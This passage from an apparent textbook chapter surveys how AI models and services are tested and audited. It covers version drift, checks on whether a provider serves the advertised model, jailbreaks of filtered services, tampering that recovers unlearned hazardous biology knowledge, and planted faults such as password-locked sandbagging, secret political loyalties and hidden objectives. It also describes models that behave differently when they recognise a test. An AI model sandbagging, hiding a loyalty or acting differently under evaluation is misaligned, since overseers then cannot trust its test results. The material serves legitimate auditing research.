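Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made this check with an opinion survey. They ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, and the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March 2023 version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than random variation would explain.

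### Changes over time

Chen and colleagues also tried a popular jailbreak on 100 questions that the models should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and 96%. The gap between the two models grew from 22 points to 65 in three months. These models are long out of date, but the result shows why a ranking has to state which versions it compares.

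Scoring rules can exaggerate a change or reverse it. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version called almost every number composite, and always giving that answer would have scored 50% because half of the numbers were. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed an online checker fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text and rechecked the programs, the June share was 70%, compared with 52% in March. They published all the responses, so other people can rescore them without access to the models.

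OpenAI labelled these models as different versions, so the study doesn't show that a company changed a model without saying so. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes. They monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. Each request consisted of the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest tokens. To compare earlier and later replies, they calculated

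S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later replies, and n is the number of tokens. In laboratory tests, they judged whether S was larger than chance would produce by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and recalculating it. This method could detect a single step of extra training.

For the live endpoints, they used a much stricter threshold. S had to exceed 1, corresponding to a change in probability by a factor of about 2.7, and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even so, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. The providers Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

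This works out to 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes happened at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of changing during a three-month study. The rate ranged from zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year at Fireworks.

A suspected change doesn't show that robustness has changed. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the 37 suspected changes probably reflected only a superficial difference in how the service split text into tokens. The method works better as a cheap way to decide when to rerun a fuller test, since hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on that gateway also began rejecting requests for fewer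 than 16 tokens.

A change in a service can reverse a test result. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT models respond to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested the models through OpenRouter's API in October 2025 and compared the results with those another project got in August from the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as good behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In October, the ratio was about the reverse. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in the testing procedure is unlikely to explain GPT-5's reversal.

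The GPT-5 endpoint's name ended in "latest". Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that a provider can point such a name at a new version without changing the name.

### Copies from other providers

Many companies offer the same open models, but they don't all run them the same way. To save money, a provider may quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. It may also retrain the model or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's output that identifies the text as machine-written.

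Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such changes from text alone. The tester collects responses to the same prompts from the published weights and from the provider, then counts the positions at which two responses match. If the two sources behave identically, a pair of responses from different sources should match as often as a pair from the same source. The test estimates the difference

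D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where E is an average, k is the number of matching positions, a and a′ are responses from the published weights, and b and b′ are responses from the provider.

Suppose the published model answers a one-word question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while the provider's copy answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Counting each answer as a single position, two responses from the published model match 82% of the time, two from the provider's copy match 52% of the time, and one from each match 58% of the time. D is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if the models were identical. A comparison at temperature zero would miss this difference because both models would answer "yes".

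In simulations with ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models from nine providers, at less than $1 per audit. They found that 11 of the endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. By the test's measure, one endpoint from the company Perplexity was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

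A difference doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also change a model's outputs through temperature scaling, limits on which tokens it may pick, penalties for repetition and default system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request). The difference may matter to someone repeating a robustness test, whatever its cause. But Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between D and differences in coding accuracy, so the tester has to rerun the robustness test to see whether the result has changed.

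*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same method on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer companies' official models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 from one reseller differed statistically from the official versions on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled responses.

A provider might also replace a model for only some requests. Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of requests to the advertised model and 30% of requests to a cheaper one. If the provider sends a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the expected success rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, more than twice the advertised model's rate. API-TAIL tries to detect this by looking for individual responses that would be unusual for the advertised model, since legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the responses together.

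A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. The tester would then measure 2% while ordinary users faced a higher rate. Specially constructed queries are easier to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to withstand this evasion. For each prompt, the tester gets one response from the provider and several from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates where the provider's response ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test requires a trusted copy, so outsiders can use it only for open models.

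### The model and the system around it

A commercial service usually includes more than a model, so a black-box test could give very different results for two services with the same weights. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, has some of these safeguards removed.

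Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share could be far higher in a jailbreak test, which consists largely of requests the classifiers are meant to catch. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 therefore describes the whole service and doesn't show how well the underlying model would resist without the classifiers. The settings also matter, because a customer can set Fable 5 either to refuse flagged requests or to pass them to Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

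Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 on June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anyone who had tested Fable 5 on June 10 had to wait until July to repeat the test, and was then testing a different system under the same name.

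Results can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using the same 14 opening prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the ChatGPT website and the API. OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions they used as a way to evaluate the models behind the website. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5 on the website, and roughly six times as much or more through the API. These ratios are rough because the sample was small and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

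A company choosing a chatbot for its customers should test the finished product, including its filters. Someone comparing model architectures should remove the filters or use the same ones for every model.

### Attacks on four cloud services

A black-box tester can attack a finished product without its maker's help. Brunner did this with image-labelling services from Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Google. He wanted to alter a photograph of pedestrians so that the services no longer reported any people. His attack started with a photograph of a bald eagle and made it more like the pedestrian photograph, keeping only changes for which the results included none of about 20 labels, such as "person", "crowd" and "footwear".

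The services charged about $1 per 1,000 queries, so an attack with 3,000 queries cost about $3. Brunner's full benchmark would have cost several thousand dollars.

The attack worked on all four services. The changes were barely noticeable in the image that fooled Microsoft's service but visible in the one that fooled Amazon's. Amazon's service seemed to treat the altered image as a painting, Clarifai's reported a bird, and Google's replaced the label "pedestrian" with "fun".

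These results prove that each service had a flaw, but they aren't a fair basis for ranking the services. Brunner used only one photograph. He attacked the Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai services in February 2021, with 3,000 queries each. He had attacked Google's service in January 2019, with an older version of the attack and 1,000 queries. He reused that result because he had since joined Google's parent company, and he warns that it isn't directly comparable with the others.

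Brunner concludes that the services probably lacked very strong defences. A single success is weak evidence for this, because in his benchmark the attack beat the most robust defended network on 26% of images within 2,500 queries. Success against all three services in 2021 is stronger evidence, although he used the same photograph each time.

He expected updates to make his altered images stop working, and suggested running the attack again if they did. An update might block an old image and leave the service just as easy to fool, so resending that image shows only whether that flaw remains. A new attack can show whether the service is still vulnerable. Even without an update, a second attack might be blocked by a service that has kept a record of the first. Brunner suggests that services could detect attackers by their long series of nearly identical images.

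### Withdrawn services and stored weights

A black-box test may need only a list of inputs and a short program to send them, and it measures what users encounter. But someone else owns the system and can withdraw it before the test is repeated. Anyscale, one of the providers in Gao and colleagues' study, withdrew its endpoints in August 2024. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the safety of three OpenAI models, two of which the company had already marked as deprecated, a usual step before withdrawal.

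Anyone who stores an open model's weights can repeat a test years later, as researchers can with RobustBench's image classifiers. They can also run white-box attacks that didn't exist when the model was first tested. But the weights don't include the filters, routing and system prompt that were deployed with the model. For example, a stored copy of Fable 5's weights would be the same model as Mythos 5, without the classifiers that distinguish Fable 5.

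If a service changes and a later test gives a different result, the earlier result may still have been correct at the time. Readers need a detailed record to tell whether the service changed or the first test was wrong.

### What a report should record

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, interface and dates | A name ending in "latest" can refer to different versions, and an API may behave differently from a website |
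| Temperature, other sampling settings, system prompt and reasoning setting | Each can change the answers |
| Filters, and which model answered each request, where the provider reveals this | Some answers may come from a different model |
| Inputs, attack code, random seeds, query budget and number of tries | Another tester needs these to run the same attack |
| All responses, including refusals and errors, and the judge's version and instructions | Others can rescore the answers after the service has gone |
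| For open models, a copy or digital fingerprint of the weights, their numerical precision, and the software and hardware | The same weights can give different answers on different equipment |

The reasoning setting is easy to overlook. Kaplan trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan studied only two small models and changed them deliberately, but a test with reasoning on could miss a problem that appears when a customer turns it off to save money.

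Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the tester compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much the results vary by chance. Suppose one test finds four harmful answers in 1,000 and a later test finds nine in 1,000. An unchanged model would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. A report that finds no change should therefore state how large a change the test could have missed.

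## Finding the cause of a failure with and without internal access

A tester who can reproduce a failure may still not know why it happens. "Why" can stand for three different questions:

- Which inputs trigger the failure?
- Which feature of those inputs does the model rely on?
- Which part of the model, or which step in its training, produces the failure?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an error by the open model Gemma-3-27B, which was asked to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 answers.

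The script triggers the error because its parameter names are misleading. The experiment doesn't show which weights make Gemma rely on the names over the arithmetic, or what training text led to this behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say their explanations describe only behaviour.

### Inputs that separate two features

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture go together, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two a classifier relies on. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture.

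This test needs only the final decision, so it can compare classifiers of any architecture that share the relevant labels. The team also trained a network of the same design on pictures with altered textures, and that network relied more on shape. This suggests that the training data is a cause of the preference, but the team had to change the training to find it.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the same idea for language models. Their system collects 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an investigator model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. The agent can test only the causes it proposes, and one edit may change several things. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they rely on the measured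 effects of the edits instead.

### Why queries can't locate the faulty part

Networks with different internal structures can give identical answers. The two described earlier both calculate 3x₁ + 4x₂, one with a single neuron and the other with two, so a tester cannot distinguish them by querying them. If the correct sum were 3x₁ + 5x₂, a developer could repair the one-neuron network by changing one weight, but would have to choose between two neurons in the other.

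Locating the faulty part of a model requires reading or altering its weights or activations. Even the weights don't show which training examples shaped them, so tracing a fault to the data requires training records or a new training run. Comparing a query attack with a gradient attack can reveal gradient masking, but the gradient attack needs internal access.

### The argument over audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit of an AI system. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think to try. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without removing the flaw. Auditors also can't study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it. Once they find a failure, the main remedy they can offer is more training on the failed examples, which may leave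 the underlying problem in place. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. To rule this out with queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't happen. With internal access, the auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activity, to tell the two kinds of user apart. Casper and colleagues consider the probe's failure to do so stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers. It isn't proof, because a more complex probe might succeed. If the probe does succeed, the model may hold the information without using it.

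Auditors can run other checks if they have training records. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training sets that found hateful and abusive material earlier checks had missed. An auditor who knows that a company used an unrepresentative group of people to produce training data also knows which biases to test for.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the opposing case for black-box audits, arguing that they work on any kind of model, carry less risk than audits with more access, and show how the system would behave in practice. It adds that a pattern in a model's internal activity matters to users only if it affects the output. But the paper treats black-box access only as a minimum and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two positions are closer than the titles suggest.

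The main objection to internal access is that weights or trade secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues offer three replies:

- **Remote access.** The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the auditors' white-box tests there. Designing such a service is still an open problem, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.
- **Work on site.** Auditors visit the developer's offices and use a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
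- **Legal duties.** Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

Their answer on cost is much weaker. They note that other industries accept the expense of on-site audits, but they add that evaluating advanced systems takes computing power and expertise, and that private money had paid for most audits so far. They also concede that nobody could yet explain in detail how the most advanced models work internally. Auditors with internal access can therefore look for the cause of a failure but may lack the tools to find it.

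### Tests that alter the model

A model that no longer answers dangerous questions may have lost the knowledge or only the tendency to reveal it, and prompting may not show which. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish the two by changing the model itself.

They used eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove knowledge, to suppress what Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned about hazardous biology. Counting versions saved at different stages of training, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six removed weights, disturbed the model's internal activity, or fine-tuned it (trained it a little more). The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

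| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester with only the prompt attacks would conclude that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but most of it came back after tampering. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights, although some of the examples were biology papers that could have taught the model part of it. The method in the last row resisted the attacks best, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

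The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack for 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, even for a model that the public can only query. This estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit, and all 65 models were derived from the same original model.

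The experiment compares changing the prompt with changing the model, not black-box with white-box access, because two of the five prompt attacks used gradients. A ranking of models by resistance to fine-tuning would also have to fix the number of examples and steps, much as a test using query attacks has to fix the number of queries. The ranking couldn't include an ordinary decision tree, which has no comparable form of extra training.

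### Planted faults and blind testers

Researchers can measure how well testers find the cause of a failure by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to people or AI agents who don't know what the fault is. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams with different levels of access looked for a hidden objective in a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

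The testers did badly in a later contest, described in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained two language models to score below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The testers, a second team, had to identify the underperforming models.

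In the first phase, the testers could read answers, try prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two faulty models and labeling all three harmless ones faulty. The faulty models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. A probe identified one of them, but the double negatives caused false positives.

In the second phase, the testers could also train the models. Training on a single worked example restored a faulty model's full performance, but training sometimes improved harmless models too. The testers ended with two of five correct. Training was therefore better at removing the fault than at showing which models had it.

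### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human testers with an AI agent so they could repeat the experiment many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration, or 896 runs in all, and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

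Three of the black-box tools change the usual form of a conversation. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text without the chat format. In the assisted versions, a second model writes many varied prompts for the tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
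| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three black-box tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Honesty steering, which pushes the model's internal activity towards a pattern linked with honest answers, did worst because it led models to report faults they didn't have. Other white-box tools helped with some models, but none matched the assisted black-box tools overall.

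One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent its clue. With assisted user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two versions of the model, while no white-box tool helped.

Ordinary chat uncovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs on one version of the model. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label, raised this to eight runs. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, raised it to 14, and assisted prefilling raised it to 15.

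These results are good evidence that black-box tools can reveal a planted behaviour. They provide little evidence about which part of the model produces it, because the agent only had to name the behaviour. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer the three special tools, so outside testers of a commercial service may not have them. Since every model had a planted fault, the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model without one.

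### A fault with a narrow trigger

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a fault that is much harder to come across. They trained three Qwen models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The training data included similar conversations about other politicians, in which the model refused. The fault appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and in at most 2.5% of those that didn't.

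They tried five black-box methods, including direct questions and prefilling, with different amounts of advance knowledge. The methods never revealed the fault when the tester didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the tester knew what kind of user would activate it. When the tester knew the politician's name, the best method revealed the fault in 17% of answers. Each result of zero detections is based on only 30 answers, so the true detection rate for any one method and model could be up to about 10%.

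Even a tester who knows exactly what to look for needs an unaltered model for comparison. An automated tester with this knowledge drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three altered models, but the smallest Qwen model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had altered it. Searching for an unknown loyalty among 100 possible politicians and 100 possible activating conditions would take 200,000 conversations, at 20 for each combination.

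Training records gave a better chance of finding the cause. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the top rating was. A sample of 100 would contain about 12 poisoned conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the model missed many of them, but catching even one could prompt an investigation.

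Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods. They suggest that probes might succeed where queries failed, but their experiment can't show it.

### Clinical models audited by queries

Queries did far better in a November 2026 experiment. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records of stroke patients. They used four types of model: logistic regression, a neural network, boosted trees, and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate effects for each input. One model of each type predicted death and the other predicted death or dependency.

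They made three faulty copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk, for example at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty copies. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

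A program written to look for these three kinds of fault found all 24. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra didn't mention planted faults, but they named the same three kinds of problem. Neither result shows how well an auditor would do with an unexpected kind of fault.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. In the faulty models, the planted fault nearly always came first on the list, which makes a long list easier to use. But 21 of the 24 runs on sound models listed at least one problem.

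The number of reported problems depended heavily on the type of model. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 1.5 problems per run for logistic regressions, 4.1 for neural networks, 19.0 for boosted trees and 22.5 for explainable boosting machines. The last two produce predictions that change in steps by design, and most of the reports were about steps. Ranking the models by the number of reported problems would therefore largely measure their architecture, even though every model had the same black-box audit.

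In the small white-box part of the experiment, GPT-6 Astra also audited the two sound neural networks with access to their weights and wrote a formula to imitate each one. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them. These percentages measure how well the auditor described the networks, not how well it found faults.

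*Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, used simulated clinical networks with up to 38,401 weights. Language models with a calculation tool audited these networks just as well without the weights as with them. These networks are far smaller than a language model, and an auditor can vary each of their inputs separately.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the difference comes from how often the fault is triggered. In the clinical models, the faulty subgroups covered 6% to 13% of patients. Even at 6%, 50 random queries have a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient. The auditor could also change one of the model's 25 inputs at a time and see how the prediction changed. Lamerton and Roger's fault required a certain politician and a certain kind of user in the same conversation, and no short list covers what people might say to a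 language model. At the extreme, no feasible number of queries would reveal the cryptographic backdoors described earlier.

How researchers train a fault into a model also affects how easily an agent can find it. AuditBench planted some behaviours with documents that describe them and others with sample conversations that demonstrate them. It planted the same 14 behaviours in the easiest and hardest groups of models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Assisted text completion worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because it had them write the kind of text they had learned from. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

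Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with more control. They planted three harmless habits in small language models, such as steering talk of food towards Italian dishes. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method, with few exceptions. White-box tools still found the habits much more easily in some models than in others. The habits were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training data. They were harder still to detect in models trained to imitate the answers of a model that already had the habit.

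Testers also differ in how well they use their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered an unassisted text-completion tool, AuditBench's agent never used it. In another case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Taylor and colleagues' human testers had a probe that correctly flagged a faulty model, but they relied too much on reading the model's answers. A low success rate for a white-box tool may therefore mean that the tester misread a useful signal.

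### Planted faults and natural ones

A fault that researchers plant with brief extra training may be easier to see inside a model than one that develops naturally. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted fault often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may be active internally even though nothing in the prompt refers to it. In a natural failure such as Gemma's error with the script, the cause is already in the prompt, so its presence in the model's activity is expected.

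One study used natural behaviours to test three tools for reading a model's internal activity. A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 was given a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate, although similar tools had helped to find planted faults. The tools usually showed both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

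This result is a strong reason not to rely on success with planted faults. But the test was about which feature of the prompt mattered, which anyone with query access can find out by editing the prompt. It also excluded tools that alter internal activity, because using them would have been close to running the experiment. The result therefore doesn't show whether internal access can locate the part of a model, or the step in its training, that causes a natural failure.

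Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. They note that if a model instead came to underperform through its own reasoning, its written reasoning might show this, although the model might also adapt to resist the testers.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves under test as it does in use. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during one. This can make a comparison unfair even if every model gets the same prompts. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of requests in ordinary use and to none when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 60% of the test prompts and the second 10%, their measured rates will be 4% and 9%, and the first will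 seem more than twice as safe.

A black-box tester can remove details that make a prompt look like a test and see whether the answers change. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using their automated edits for this. But the tester has to guess which details matter, and removing them may also change the task. The tester can also count how often a model writes that it is probably being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

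Developers can look for unspoken recognition in a model's internal activity. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic did this in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Internal tools gave Anthropic evidence that no transcript could, but in the system cards it mostly hedges on how far to trust that evidence, because there is no independent way to check what the model had recognised.
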